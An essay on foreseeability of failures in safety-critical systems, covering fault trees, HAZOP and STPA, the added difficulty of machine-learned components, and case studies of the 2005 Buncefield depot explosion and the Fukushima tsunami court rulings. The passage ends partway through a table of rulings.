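# Foreseeability of failures in machine-learned safety-critical systems

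## How accident analysts trace causes, and what a learned component changes

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. Examples include nuclear reactors, aircraft, chemical plants and cars. Engineers who build such systems carry out a risk assessment in advance. They list the ways the system could do harm, estimate how likely and how severe each would be, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is one that society will tolerate. When an accident happens anyway, investigators work back from the damage to its causes, and someone eventually asks whether the engineers should have foreseen it in their risk assessment.

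Tracing the causes of an accident is harder when the system contains a learned component, a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing out as rules. More and more safety-critical systems contain one, such as the software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera image. Such a component can fail on an input that nobody thought of, even when its wiring and code have no faults and it does exactly what its training made it do. Analysts developed their methods for systems of pumps, valves and operators, and most of the trouble with learned components arises where one of those methods needs something that the component does not supply.

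### Methods for tracing causes

Root-cause analysis asks why an accident happened, then why that cause arose, and so on backwards. Its best-known form, asking "why?" five times, comes from Toyota's factories in Japan. Suppose a press crushes a worker's hand because the guard was open while the press ran. The switch that should have cut the power had stuck, because nobody had serviced it for two years. The plant had halved its maintenance crew because a competitor had cut its prices. Each of these answers is true, but nothing in the chain shows the analyst where to stop.

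Investigators use a stop rule, often a tacit one, to decide how far back to trace causes. They stop at a cause whose removal looks sufficient to prevent a recurrence, and call it the root cause. If a switch failed, its maker will tend to stop at the switch, and a labour inspector at the servicing interval. Neither is likely to go back as far as a competitor's prices, because neither can do anything about them. So two competent investigations can agree on every fact and still name different root causes.

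A fault tree is a diagram of this backward reasoning. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 (some histories give 1961) for the launch control system of the Minuteman I missile, according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*. The analyst picks one unwanted event, the top event, and identifies its immediate causes, then the causes of those. An OR gate passes a fault upwards if any one of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate only if all of them do. The analyst gives a probability to each basic event at the bottom of the tree, such as "pump fails to start", and does not break it down further. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed.

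Analysts trace a failure back one step at a time so that they don't miss possible causes. If no water leaves a valve, the valve may have stuck, or no water may have reached it. An analyst who jumps straight to the empty tank upstream misses the possibility that the valve stuck. Even a careful tree leaves out some of what can go wrong. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) point out in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that a fault tree includes only the faults that contribute to its one top event and that the analyst considers realistic.

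Fault trees need a stop rule too, and the handbooks state one explicitly. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), call it the limit of resolution. An analyst who wants to calculate a probability should set that limit at component failures for which data are obtainable. Stamatelatos and colleagues add that analysts have gone too deep more often than not deep enough. A valve has over a hundred parts, and hardly anyone keeps failure records for each part, so in practice analysts set basic events at the level where records exist.

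An event tree runs forwards from one initiating failure, such as a burst pipe. It branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works, until every branch ends in a safe shutdown or some degree of harm. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the likelihood of that ending. Event trees became widely known through the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), whose team credited both event trees and fault trees to a decade of work at the Department of Defense and NASA.

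The British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, in the 1960s. A team goes through a design part by part and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late" to what each part is supposed to do, which yields possible deviations such as "no flow" in a cooling pipe. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would stop it. The team can identify an accident that no one has seen before, but only if someone on the team can imagine a cause.

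System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is the newest of these methods. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it because accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, in which controllers send commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, give it wrongly or give it at the wrong time. Finally, they look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command. STPA assigns no failure probabilities, which makes it attractive when these are unknown, but the last step still depends on people thinking of the scenarios.

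### One fault tree with numbers

Take a plant that loses its normal cooling 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. Two backup pumps stand ready, each of which fails on demand with probability 0.01, and either one alone can cool the plant. The top event is "no cooling". Below it stands an AND gate with three inputs: normal cooling lost, pump A fails, pump B fails. These three together form the only minimal cut set. If the pumps fail independently of each other, the arithmetic is

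0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year,

or once in 100,000 years.

Now suppose that a tenth of pump failures have a common cause, one condition that disables both pumps together. A bad batch of lubricant would do it, or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice in one afternoon. Each pump's 0.01 then splits into 0.009 that belongs to the pump alone and 0.001 that the two share. The tree acquires a second, shorter cut set (normal cooling lost, common cause occurs), and the sum becomes

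0.1 × (0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00011 a year,

or about once in 9,000 years. That is eleven times the first answer, though neither pump has become any less reliable.

The shared term now accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total, which makes a third identical pump much less worth buying. It would cut the frequency a hundredfold under the independence assumption, but only by about 7 per cent if a common cause reaches all three pumps. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the "tenth". The plant's own records probably provide less evidence for that number than for any other in the calculation, because both pumps rarely fail on the same day.

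### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The Reactor Safety Study was the first attempt to do this for whole nuclear power stations. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the study, which took three years, involved some 60 people and cost about four million dollars. American commercial reactors of the relevant types had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a fuel-melting accident, so the team had to calculate the risk without any such accidents to count. They used event trees to identify thousands of possible accident paths, and fault trees to estimate how likely each safeguard on a path was to fail, using records of pumps, pipes, valves and human errors. They estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors that planners expected by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

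The NRC study's team acknowledged that they could not prove they had considered every possible accident, but they thought it unlikely that they had overlooked one large enough to change the overall risk. Their argument was partly physical. Engineers knew where all the significant radioactive material in a plant was, and they understood what makes fuel melt, which had to happen in any accident that caused a large release.

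Three years later, an outside group reviewed the study for the NRC. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" with fault trees and event trees, but that analysts can show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions. The group could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but was sure the study had understated the uncertainty in that figure, partly because of how it had treated common causes. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to give high confidence in a core-melt probability far below what experience already showed.

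The group's main example was three neighbouring control rods in a boiling-water reactor, where the rods stop the chain reaction when the drive system pushes them up into the core. One rod fails about once in 10,000 demands. If rods fail independently, all three fail together once in a trillion demands. If one failure in a hundred takes the others with it, all three fail together once in a million. There was no good way to choose between these figures, so the study used their geometric mean, one in a billion. An ordinary average gives about one in two million, which is five hundred times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They preferred an estimate from operating experience. Engineers testing a reactor in Germany had once found its whole shutdown system inoperable, and that single event in 659 reactor-years implied a failure probability four to five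 times the study's.

The reviewers also complained that the NRC had not changed its research and regulatory priorities to match the study's finding that minor equipment upsets, small coolant leaks and operator errors contributed substantially to the risk. Six months after the review came out, an upset at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to a small loss of coolant through a stuck valve. The operators misread the problem, and part of the core melted, even though the risk assessment had covered that class of accident.

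### What a learned component changes

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can broadly identify and specify failure modes in advance, and that AI systems in open-ended environments break this assumption. They are mainly concerned with general-purpose AI, and the contrast with reactors is slightly overstated, since the Lewis review shows that nobody could fully specify the failure modes of a power station either. Still, a learned component does change the analysis, even when it has a single narrow job.

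A pump comes with a written specification of what it must do, including the flow rate and pressure it must deliver. For a learned component, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats a set of training examples as the specification. This specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible camera image, let alone every combination of camera image and lidar scan. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two known cases should get a response between the two known answers. The data can also specify the wrong thing, as happened with a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background as evidence for bears.

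The categories used in fault-tree analysis do not fit such a failure well. Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish a primary fault, in which a component fails under conditions for which it is qualified, from a secondary fault, in which conditions exceed its design. In their example, a tank that bursts below its pressure limit because of a bad weld has a primary fault, and one that bursts because the pressure exceeded the limit has a secondary fault. An investigator can tell which occurred from a gauge reading. A learned component has no such limit. Its makers may state an operating domain, such as motorways by day in good weather, but an input can lie inside that domain and still be unlike anything in the training data. If the component then fails, nothing has broken and no stated limit has been exceeded. Analysts instead use the term "triggering condition" for a feature of the situation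 that exposes a weakness in an unbroken component. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for the risks of systems that work as intended but meet a situation they cannot handle.

A learned component's failure probability also depends on the mix of inputs it receives. Suppose a classifier errs on one in a thousand common inputs and on one in five inputs of some rare kind. If the rare kind makes up a thousandth of the inputs, the overall error rate is about 0.0012. If the same classifier is moved to a place where the rare kind makes up a twentieth, the rate is about 0.011, nine times higher, even though its parameters haven't changed. The National Academies committee describes this happening to medical imaging systems trained on data from a university hospital and then used on military veterans or rural patients. Pumps have this problem to some degree, and Lewis and colleagues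 had already asked whether failure records from ordinary service applied to the extreme conditions of a reactor accident. But a few physical quantities capture most of what matters about a pump's surroundings, whereas an image classifier's surroundings are its input in full detail, so a failure probability of "0.01 per demand" is meaningless without a description of the demands.

Suppose the two pumps in the worked example are replaced by two redundant pedestrian detectors, each of which misses one pedestrian in a hundred. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000. But the National Academies lists gaps in training data among the causes of wrong detections, so two models trained on the same data can share the same gap. If the data contain nobody on crutches, both detectors may miss people on crutches, and the gap is then a common cause, as in the worked example.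 If both detectors always miss the same people, the second adds nothing and the joint miss rate is one in a hundred.

Joint failures are easier to measure in detectors than in pumps, because engineers can run both detectors on the same million images and count the joint misses directly. But a test set gathered in the same way as the training set will probably also lack people on crutches, so the count will be too low. The committee wants a separate team to write its own data requirements and collect its own test data, which helps to the extent that the two teams overlook different things.

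In what the National Academies committee calls an open world, such as a public road, new kinds of object will turn up even inside the operating domain, so a safe system has to detect novelty and respond to it. Novelty detectors are imperfect because a network learns to represent only the features that its training task required. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in some respect that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it just like a familiar object, and the detector will miss it. Collecting novel inputs to train a better detector is difficult because engineers who had such inputs would usually add them to the network's training data, and the inputs would then no longer be novel. Engineers can hold back some kinds of object and test the detector on those, but the resulting error rate holds only if these objects resemble the novel ones the system will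 meet in service. The National Academies says nobody can check this before deployment. It recommends an outer loop in which engineers identify novelties in service, collect data on them and retrain the network. Under this approach, some first encounters will still happen with the public present.

### Three questions inside "was it foreseeable?"

Suppose a learned system for reading chest X-rays is trained at a university hospital and then used at a hospital for veterans. A patient there has a collapsed lung and old shrapnel in his chest. The system marks his scan as normal, and he dies. Was the failure foreseeable?

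Whether the failure was foreseeable depends on what "the failure" refers to. The class of harm, a missed dangerous condition and delayed treatment, was foreseeable to anyone who had thought briefly about the product. The triggering condition, metal fragments in the image, was harder to foresee. A radiologist at the veterans' hospital could have named it immediately, but engineers who had seen only the university's patients might not have. Nobody could have foreseen the specific behaviour, which was that the network gave this scan a 97 per cent chance of being normal and would have given a far lower one if the fragment had been two centimetres to the left.

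These are answers at different levels of description, and people who argue about an accident tend to slide between them. Someone defending the system describes the event as narrowly as possible, and the narrow description is true. A critic describes it broadly, which is also true. The slide is available for pumps as well, since no engineer predicts which bearing will seize on which Tuesday, but nobody takes that as an excuse for having fitted only one pump. (The law has a standard of its own, what a careful party should have anticipated, and that standard too needs a level of description to apply to.)

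Analysts can better choose the level by asking what the designers could have done with the knowledge. Foreseeing the class of harm is enough to justify a safeguard that works whatever the trigger, such as having a doctor read every scan that the system calls normal. Foreseeing the trigger justifies a cheaper and more precise measure, such as collecting scans with shrapnel, testing the system on them and retraining it. Foreseeing the specific behaviour would add very little to what the designers could do, so the fact that it was unforeseeable is a weak excuse.

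The hard cases are those in which the class of failure was obvious but the trigger was not, and a safeguard against the whole class would have cost so much that the product was no longer worth using. For example, a hospital may have little reason to buy software that reads scans if a doctor must read every scan anyway. The committee's remarks on open worlds imply that designers who know unfamiliar inputs will arrive cannot claim surprise merely because one did. But "something unfamiliar will happen" is true of every system in an open world, and it doesn't help designers decide which safeguard to fit or how much to spend on it.

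### Coverage of hazards and coverage of inputs

The claim that a risk assessment "covered" a failure is similarly unclear. Coverage is the share of relevant items that an assessment or test set contains, and those items may be hazards or inputs.

Hazards are often few enough to list. A HAZOP of a plant with 40 sections, four quantities for each (flow, pressure, temperature, level) and seven guide words produces 1,120 prompts, which a team can work through in a few weeks. The resulting list is complete only with respect to the chosen quantities and guide words. The failures of an object detector, seen from outside, can be listed in the same way. It can miss an object, report one that is not there, put it in the wrong place, give it the wrong label or report it late. The National Academies committee says that the heart of safety engineering is to identify exhaustively all the harms a system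 could cause. That aim is reasonable at the level of hazards, despite what the Lewis review said about accident sequences.

Even if a learned component's input is only a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible inputs has more than 24,000 digits. No test set contains more than a negligible share of them. There is also no obvious single physical state, like the reactor's molten fuel, that every dangerous input has to pass through.

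An assessment can therefore cover hazards thoroughly but inputs hardly at all. The fault tree includes the event "detector misses pedestrian" in the right place, under the right gate. But the assessors lack a probability for that event that will hold for the inputs the system actually receives, and they have no sound reason to treat it as independent of the event next to it. After an accident, the parties can disagree about whether the assessors foresaw the failure, with one citing the event in the tree and another citing the missing probability.

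Measuring input coverage requires someone to sort inputs into types. The National Academies committee suggests dividing the operating domain into a catalogue of scenarios and requiring a set accuracy in each, but grants that a public road is much harder to divide up than a warehouse. The coverage percentage depends on how the inputs are divided. Suppose a test programme distinguishes ten kinds of weather and ten kinds of road, and has driven in 95 of the 100 combinations. Its coverage is 95 per cent. If a reviewer then splits each combination by four times of day, the same drives might fill only 200 of the 400 new cells, which would reduce coverage to 50 per cent. Statistical methods can estimate how often types that nobody has yet seen will turn up, but someone must still decide what counts as one type.

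## The Buncefield fuel depot explosion of 2005

Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil storage depot in Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London. Petrol vapour drifted off the site and exploded, and the fire spread to more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. The explosion injured over 40 people and caused about £1 billion of damage. Nobody died. Businesses on the industrial estate next door employed about 16,500 people, but the estate was quiet at six on a Sunday morning.

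The depot's safety depended on a gauge, a switch and a few people watching a screen, with no learned components. Fault trees and HAZOP were made for systems of this kind. Investigators reconstructed the chain of failures almost to the minute, but they found it much harder to decide whether the site's risk assessment should have included the explosion.

### From a stuck gauge to an explosion

An investigation board with an independent chairman supervised the inquiry until 2008. The COMAH Competent Authority did not publish the root causes until 2011, after the criminal trials, in *Buncefield*. The authority consists of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency and regulates major-hazard sites in England and Wales.

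Tank 912 could hold six million litres. A pipeline began to fill it with unleaded petrol at 18:50 on the Saturday. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, so the level shown on the control-room screen stopped rising while the tank continued to fill. The supervisors relied on three alarms to know when a tank was getting full, but all three took their reading from the stuck gauge. An independent high-level switch near the top of the tank should then have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a further alarm. The switch failed to do either, and petrol began to pour out of vents in the roof.

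The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board calculated in 2006 that the overflow started at about 05:20. The Competent Authority later put it at 05:37. At the recorded flow rates, an overflow starting at 05:20 would have released about 400,000 litres in 41 minutes, and one starting at 05:37 about 250,000 litres in 24 minutes. The Competent Authority's figure of "over 250,000" litres fits the later time better.

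At 05:38, cameras first showed a white mist leaving the walled area around the tank. There was almost no wind, and the cloud spread until it was about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed it and alerted the staff. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump, and the cloud exploded almost immediately.

The switch had failed because of a missing padlock. Its maker, TAV Engineering, had given it a lever for routine tests, and raising the lever simulated a full tank. The same design could be installed to detect low levels, in which case staff tested it by lowering the lever. On a high-level switch like Tank 912's, lowering the lever disabled the switch. The padlock held the lever in the safe middle position. TAV did not explain this to the installer, Motherwell Control Systems, whose staff seem to have thought the padlock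 was there to stop tampering and left it off. Without it, the lever could stay down after a test or fall down by itself, and nobody at the depot knew that the lever's position mattered.

The gauge had already stuck 14 times in the 102 days since the tank returned from maintenance. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called Motherwell, which also maintained the gauge but never properly identified why it stuck. The supervisors did not use the defect log consistently, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed.

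### The overflow as a fault tree

With "petrol overflows from Tank 912" as the top event, the tree has an AND gate with three inputs:

- The pipeline delivers more petrol than the tank has room for.
- The supervisors do not stop the delivery, because the gauge sticks, OR they miss an alarm, OR they knowingly fill past it.
- The switch does not stop the delivery, because its lever is down, OR its sensor fails, OR a pipeline valve stays open.

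The minimal cut set that occurred was an oversized delivery, a stuck gauge and a lowered lever. A HAZOP team that applied the guide word "more" to the tank level would have had to ask about the gauge and the switch straight away. The lever was less obvious, but anyone who asked how the switch could be disabled would have found it in the design. The COMAH Competent Authority wrote that its findings contained no new lessons about preventing major accidents. It also found that nobody had assessed the risks of control-room operations.

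The supervisors could have estimated a frequency for this fault tree from the site's own experience. Fourteen failures in 102 days is about 50 a year. If one in a hundred of them coincided with a delivery too large for the tank and went unnoticed, and the switch failed once in a hundred demands, the tank would overflow about once in 200 years. With the lever down, the switch failed every time, which raises the rate to about one overflow every two years. Only the first "one in a hundred" is a guess, and the supervisors could have improved on it.

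The gauge and the switch were also less independent than the tree implies. The same contractor maintained both, and poor record-keeping hid the faults in both. The gauge was unreliable and the switch was often disabled, so the problems with each made the site depend more on the other. One supervisor had asked for a back-up switch because he no longer trusted the gauge. Supervisors also kept an alarm clock in the control room, partly to remind themselves that a tank was nearly full.

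The display also had a red emergency stop button, but nobody had connected it to the valves, and some of the supervisors did not know this. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the gauge software could raise an alarm if a tank's level did not match its expected movement, but nobody appears to have set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night. The Competent Authority describes this kind of alarm only as a feature of later versions of the software.

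The Competent Authority found that strain on the site contributed to these failures. Throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes for 84 hours in a week, and had little control over two of the three pipelines that fed their tanks. Shortly before the explosion, the flow into Tank 912 rose from 550 to about 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. The legal operator, Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), was a joint venture of Total and Chevron with no employees and a board that met twice a year. The sentencing judge thought the companies' failings had more to do with slackness and complacency than with cost-cutting.

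### What the safety report left out

British law required HOSL to submit a safety report on its major hazards by July 2003. The worst credible accident in the report was a large pool fire, in which spilled fuel burns where it lies. The report therefore allowed for a large escape of petrol, but not for the petrol forming a vapour cloud and exploding, as it did in 2005.

Burning gas does little damage by pressure if it can expand freely, so explosion experts looked for something that would confine a cloud or speed up the flame. In a building, the walls confine the gas. In a chemical works, closely packed pipes make the flow turbulent, which speeds up the flame and so makes the flow more turbulent still. Most of the cloud at the fuel depot had neither walls nor dense pipework around it. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* (2007) concluded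 that no major hazard assessment of the depot would have anticipated so severe an explosion. Even after the explosion, the advisory group could not find a single scenario that explained all the damage. It suspected that trees and undergrowth along a lane beside the depot had sped up the flame as pipework does.

Later research supported them. FABIG, a technical group on fires and blasts, lists among its lessons that vegetation can speed up a flame, and that a flame in a large cloud with dense enough obstacles can become a detonation, which travels faster than sound. The calm night also mattered, since wind would have diluted the vapour. HSE's *Review of vapour cloud explosion incidents* found that a high proportion of large vapour cloud explosions happen in little or no wind.

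The gap was therefore in the branches of the event tree that follow an escape of petrol. A HAZOP team needs no special knowledge to list a tank overflow, but the consequences it lists depend on what its members believe about petrol vapour in the open. In 2003 they would probably have listed a fire.

The safety report had other gaps, unrelated to the physics of the explosion. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the site's risk assessments had not covered a fire in more than one tank, or the failure of the walls meant to contain a spill, although the operator already knew that fires could spread in this way. According to the report, the walls met industry codes, but their joints were neither watertight nor fire-resistant. A contractor had written the report, and HOSL's board had never scrutinised it. The regulators had still not finished assessing it when the tank overflowed, more than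 two years after the report was due.

### "Atypical" scenarios

Paltrinieri, Dechy and colleagues (2012), in *Lessons Learned from Toulouse and Buncefield Disasters*, took Buncefield as a model case of what risk assessments omit. They paired it with the 2001 explosion of an ammonium nitrate store at a French fertiliser factory, which killed 30 people. The worst case in the factory's safety reports had been a fire. They call the scenarios behind accidents like these two "atypical", meaning they depart from the accidents analysts normally expect, so hazard studies either fail to identify them or leave them out without a proper assessment.

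*Atypical Accident Scenarios* (Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues, 2013) sorts atypical scenarios by whether knowledge of them already existed. An "unknown known" is an event that analysts could have known about, because it had happened before or someone had studied it. An "unknown unknown" has left no such record. A better search of the literature can turn up an unknown known, but for an unknown unknown a company can only watch for general signs of trouble, such as poor communication and unrecorded faults.

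Buncefield counts as an unknown known under this scheme. *Prevention of atypical accident scenarios* (Paltrinieri, Cozzani and colleagues, 2012) lists seven earlier vapour cloud explosions at oil depots, from Houston in 1962 to Laem Chabang, Thailand, in 1999, or about one every six years. Two more followed in 2009, in Puerto Rico and at Jaipur in India.

Buncefield's classification as an unknown known is less secure than the list makes it look, because it depends on how the explosion is described. Lord Newton, who chaired the investigation board, wrote that the industry and the relevant experts in Britain had at first regarded the explosion as unprecedented, and that the earlier incidents came to light only afterwards. As far as the board could tell, nobody had investigated those incidents thoroughly, so it could not say how similar they were. It was on record by 2005 that a petrol cloud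 can explode at a fuel depot, but probably not, at least in a usable form, that such a cloud can produce pressures this high with almost no pipework around it.

The researchers propose a remedy for each kind of omission. For unknown knowns, they add a step to ordinary hazard identification in which analysts search past accidents and studies for scenarios missing from their own list. When the researchers applied this step to a depot like Buncefield, it produced the right scenario, including the way petrol breaks into droplets as it falls from the top of a tank. But they did this after the Buncefield investigators had published their findings. A fairer test would use only material published before December 2005. It would also count how many other remote scenarios the search returned, because a team cannot finish its work if it must take every one of them seriously.

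Paltrinieri and colleagues suggest early-warning indicators for unknown unknowns, such as how often a site has reviewed its safety report in the last five years, and claim that these would probably have prevented Buncefield. Their evidence is that the indicators match the causes of the accident, but they derived some of the indicators from those causes, so a match was to be expected. They acknowledge that nobody can now analyse such a depot without being influenced by what happened. The depot also already had warning signs. A gauge stuck every week and an operations manager offered to resign over the pressure of work, but nobody acted on these signs.

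### How much a hazard study misses

Calculating the share of hazards that a HAZOP team finds would require a complete list of the plant's hazards, which is what the team is trying to produce. Researchers can instead check whether the team had identified an accident that happened later. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes how Jamal and colleagues compared HAZOP with STPA in this way in 2022.

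The comparison used a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant. Before start-up, a team of experienced specialists carried out a HAZOP, with independent reviews, and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP had missed one contributing cause, the need for a sealing gas supply valve to close when a particular reactor shut down. A separate team, using only information from before start-up and knowing nothing of the fire, then applied STPA to the same system and identified the causes and the corrective actions. This team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team, took less than half the time, and knew less about the plant.

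This result favours STPA, but it comes from one incident at one plant. By Leveson's account, the HAZOP had already missed this incident when the researchers made the comparison, so HAZOP could not have done well. Leveson lists eleven kinds of weakness that the HAZOP did not adequately consider, mostly involving automation and how people use it, but lists no hazards that HAZOP found and STPA missed. She also invented STPA, so she is not neutral. A defender of HAZOP could reply that "valve does not close" is an ordinary HAZOP deviation, so that team may be at fault rather than the method. Leveson calls HAZOP very powerful, says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning, and complains that most published ones set HAZOP experts against STPA novices.

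The 436 actions also cannot be turned into a coverage rate without knowing how many hazards the plant had. The team would have found nearly all of them if there were 437, but would have missed most of them if there were 2,000.

STPA would probably have identified how the tank at Buncefield could overflow. "Supervisor does not stop the delivery when the tank is full" is an unsafe control action, and a stuck gauge is an obvious explanation to look for. STPA seems unlikely to have helped analysts foresee the explosion, because it does not tell them how petrol vapour burns. Leveson describes a similar difficulty at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, where a reactor exploded in 2014. Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but nobody had repeated the tests after the catalyst's composition changed, even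 though similar incidents had occurred at other Shell installations. Any of these methods could have caught the error if someone had questioned the belief.

### Whether the omission was reasonable

Investigators agree on how the petrol escaped but are less sure what ignited it. The Competent Authority thinks the firewater pump probably did, while the board's explosion experts thought an emergency generator in a cabin outside the depot was more likely, partly because the mixture around the pump was probably too rich in fuel. The exact source matters little, since a cloud that size, with vehicles and electrical equipment inside it, was likely to ignite from one source or another.

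They differ more over root causes. In 2018 the JRC had teams analyse Buncefield again with two formal methods for tracing organisational causes. One summary, JRC's *Highlights of our Buncefield Discussion* (2018), names HSE alongside Total and HOSL as bodies for which safety was not a priority, and cites the unfinished assessment of the safety report. The Competent Authority, of which HSE is half, put the root causes in the management of the companies. Both draw on the same facts but use different stop rules. (HSE and the Environment Agency did set up separate reviews of their own conduct.)

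The COMAH Competent Authority agreed with the companies that the explosion was not foreseeable, calling its severity "far greater than could reasonably have been anticipated" given the knowledge of the time and the conditions at the site. All five companies charged were still convicted, either by a jury or after pleading guilty. Total was fined £2.6 million, HOSL £1.45 million and Motherwell £1,000. HOSL's main offence was failing to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. Those included a large pool fire, which HOSL had foreseen and which was reason enough to fit the padlock and mend the gauge.

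The strength of the explosion mattered far more to the people who decided what could be built next to the depot. Local planners had to consult HSE about new buildings within about 190 metres of the perimeter, according to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *The Buncefield Incident* (2008). A pool fire mostly harms people close to it, but this explosion wrecked the premises of 20 businesses and made those of another 60 unusable. If HSE had treated such an explosion as credible, it would have had grounds to object to some of those buildings.

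Even the seven earlier explosions did not clearly justify keeping a large industrial estate at a distance from the depot. If the world had 5,000 comparable depots over those 43 years, the chance of an explosion at any one of them would be about one in 30,000 a year. At £1 billion per explosion, the expected damage would be about £33,000 per depot per year, which is enough to pay for a second switch and someone to check it, but hardly for keeping the estate away. However, the figure of 5,000 is invented, counting deaths would raise the expected damage, and a depot whose gauge stuck every week was far more dangerous than average. Other assumptions could justify moving the buildings.

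## The Fukushima tsunami in court

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast, and three of its reactors melted down. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had held a calculation for almost three years in which a tsunami flooded the site. Unlike the Buncefield safety report, which had left out the explosion, TEPCO's calculation included the dangerous event and gave the tsunami's height to the millimetre. Japanese courts have spent more than a decade deciding what the company's executives and the government should have done about it, and have reached conflicting conclusions.

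### How the reactors lost their cooling

The earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0, the largest ever recorded in Japan. The Supreme Court of Japan described what followed in *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022). Reactors 1 to 3 shut down automatically, but the shaking had damaged the equipment that brought in power from the grid. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so electric pumps must continue to cool it. The plant's emergency diesel generators stood with their switchgear on the ground floor or in the basement of buildings 10 metres above sea level. The tsunami flooded the ground around the main buildings to a depth of up to 5.5 metres, entered them through doors and other openings, and disabled the emergency power for reactors 1 to 4. It also disabled the batteries, except at reactor 3, where they lasted about 35 hours. The fuel overheated, hydrogen exploded, and radioactive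 material escaped.

A fault tree for this accident has an AND gate that combines the loss of grid power with the failure of the generators. The earthquake cut the grid connection, and the flood it triggered was a common cause that disabled the generators together. Analysts could have seen that the generators shared this weakness without knowing anything about earthquakes, by asking what would happen if water reached the buildings.

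### What the company and the regulator knew

When the government licensed the plant, the design tsunami was 3.122 metres high, so ground at 10 metres looked safe. In February 2002 a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose members included researchers from TEPCO and other power companies, published a method for calculating design tsunamis that started from the worst known historical tsunami for each site. The committee placed no source of large tsunamis along the trench off Fukushima, where none had occurred in recorded history.

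In July 2002 the government's Earthquake Research Committee published a different view, known as the Long-Term Assessment. It counted three large "tsunami earthquakes" along the Japan Trench since the 17th century, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. Such earthquakes shake the ground weakly for the size of wave they produce. The committee judged that the next one could occur anywhere along that stretch, including off Fukushima. It put the chance of one at about 20 per cent in 30 years and 30 per cent in 50 years, roughly what three events in 400 years would imply.

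Some other experts disputed whether all three earthquakes were of this type, or whether the seabed in the south could produce one. In 2003 the committee itself graded its confidence in both the location and the probability as C, "slightly low", because it had so few past earthquakes to base them on. In 2006 a separate government disaster council excluded the sea off Fukushima from its planning, because the plans covered only large earthquakes that had demonstrably happened before.

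The nuclear regulator asked TEPCO about the assessment within weeks of its publication. TEPCO replied that no such earthquake had ever occurred off Fukushima. The regulator told the company to find out what the assessment was based on, and TEPCO consulted one member of the panel that had drafted it. The member reported having objected, but said the panel had concluded that such earthquakes could happen anywhere. TEPCO proposed to deal with the matter through probability calculations, and the regulator accepted.

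In 2006 the regulator told all operators to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, which also covered very rare tsunamis. TEPCO had an affiliated company work out what the Long-Term Assessment would mean for Fukushima. Around April 2008 the affiliate estimated that the highest wave would reach 15.707 metres at the south-east edge of the site and flood the ground near reactor 4 to about 2.6 metres. TEPCO studied possible defences for a few months. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, deputy head of its nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to examine the estimate first. The company started no defensive works, and it gave the regulator the estimate only shortly before the disaster, if at all.

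The actual earthquake released over 20 times the energy of the one in the assessment, because several sections of the fault broke together. The tsunami near the main buildings was up to twice as deep as TEPCO had calculated, and it also came over the eastern edge of the site, where the estimate had shown no flooding.

### Six rulings on one record

These documents were at the centre of every major case, but the courts asked different questions about them.

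| Ruling | Whose foresight | Was flooding of the site foreseeable? | Would a feasible measure have prevented the accident? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai High Court, September 2020 | The industry minister | Yes, by the end of 2002 | Presumed, as the state had not shown otherwise | State liable |
| Tokyo High Court, January 2021 | The state | No | No | State not liable |
| Supreme Court, June 2022 | The industry minister | Not decided | Probably not | State not liable |
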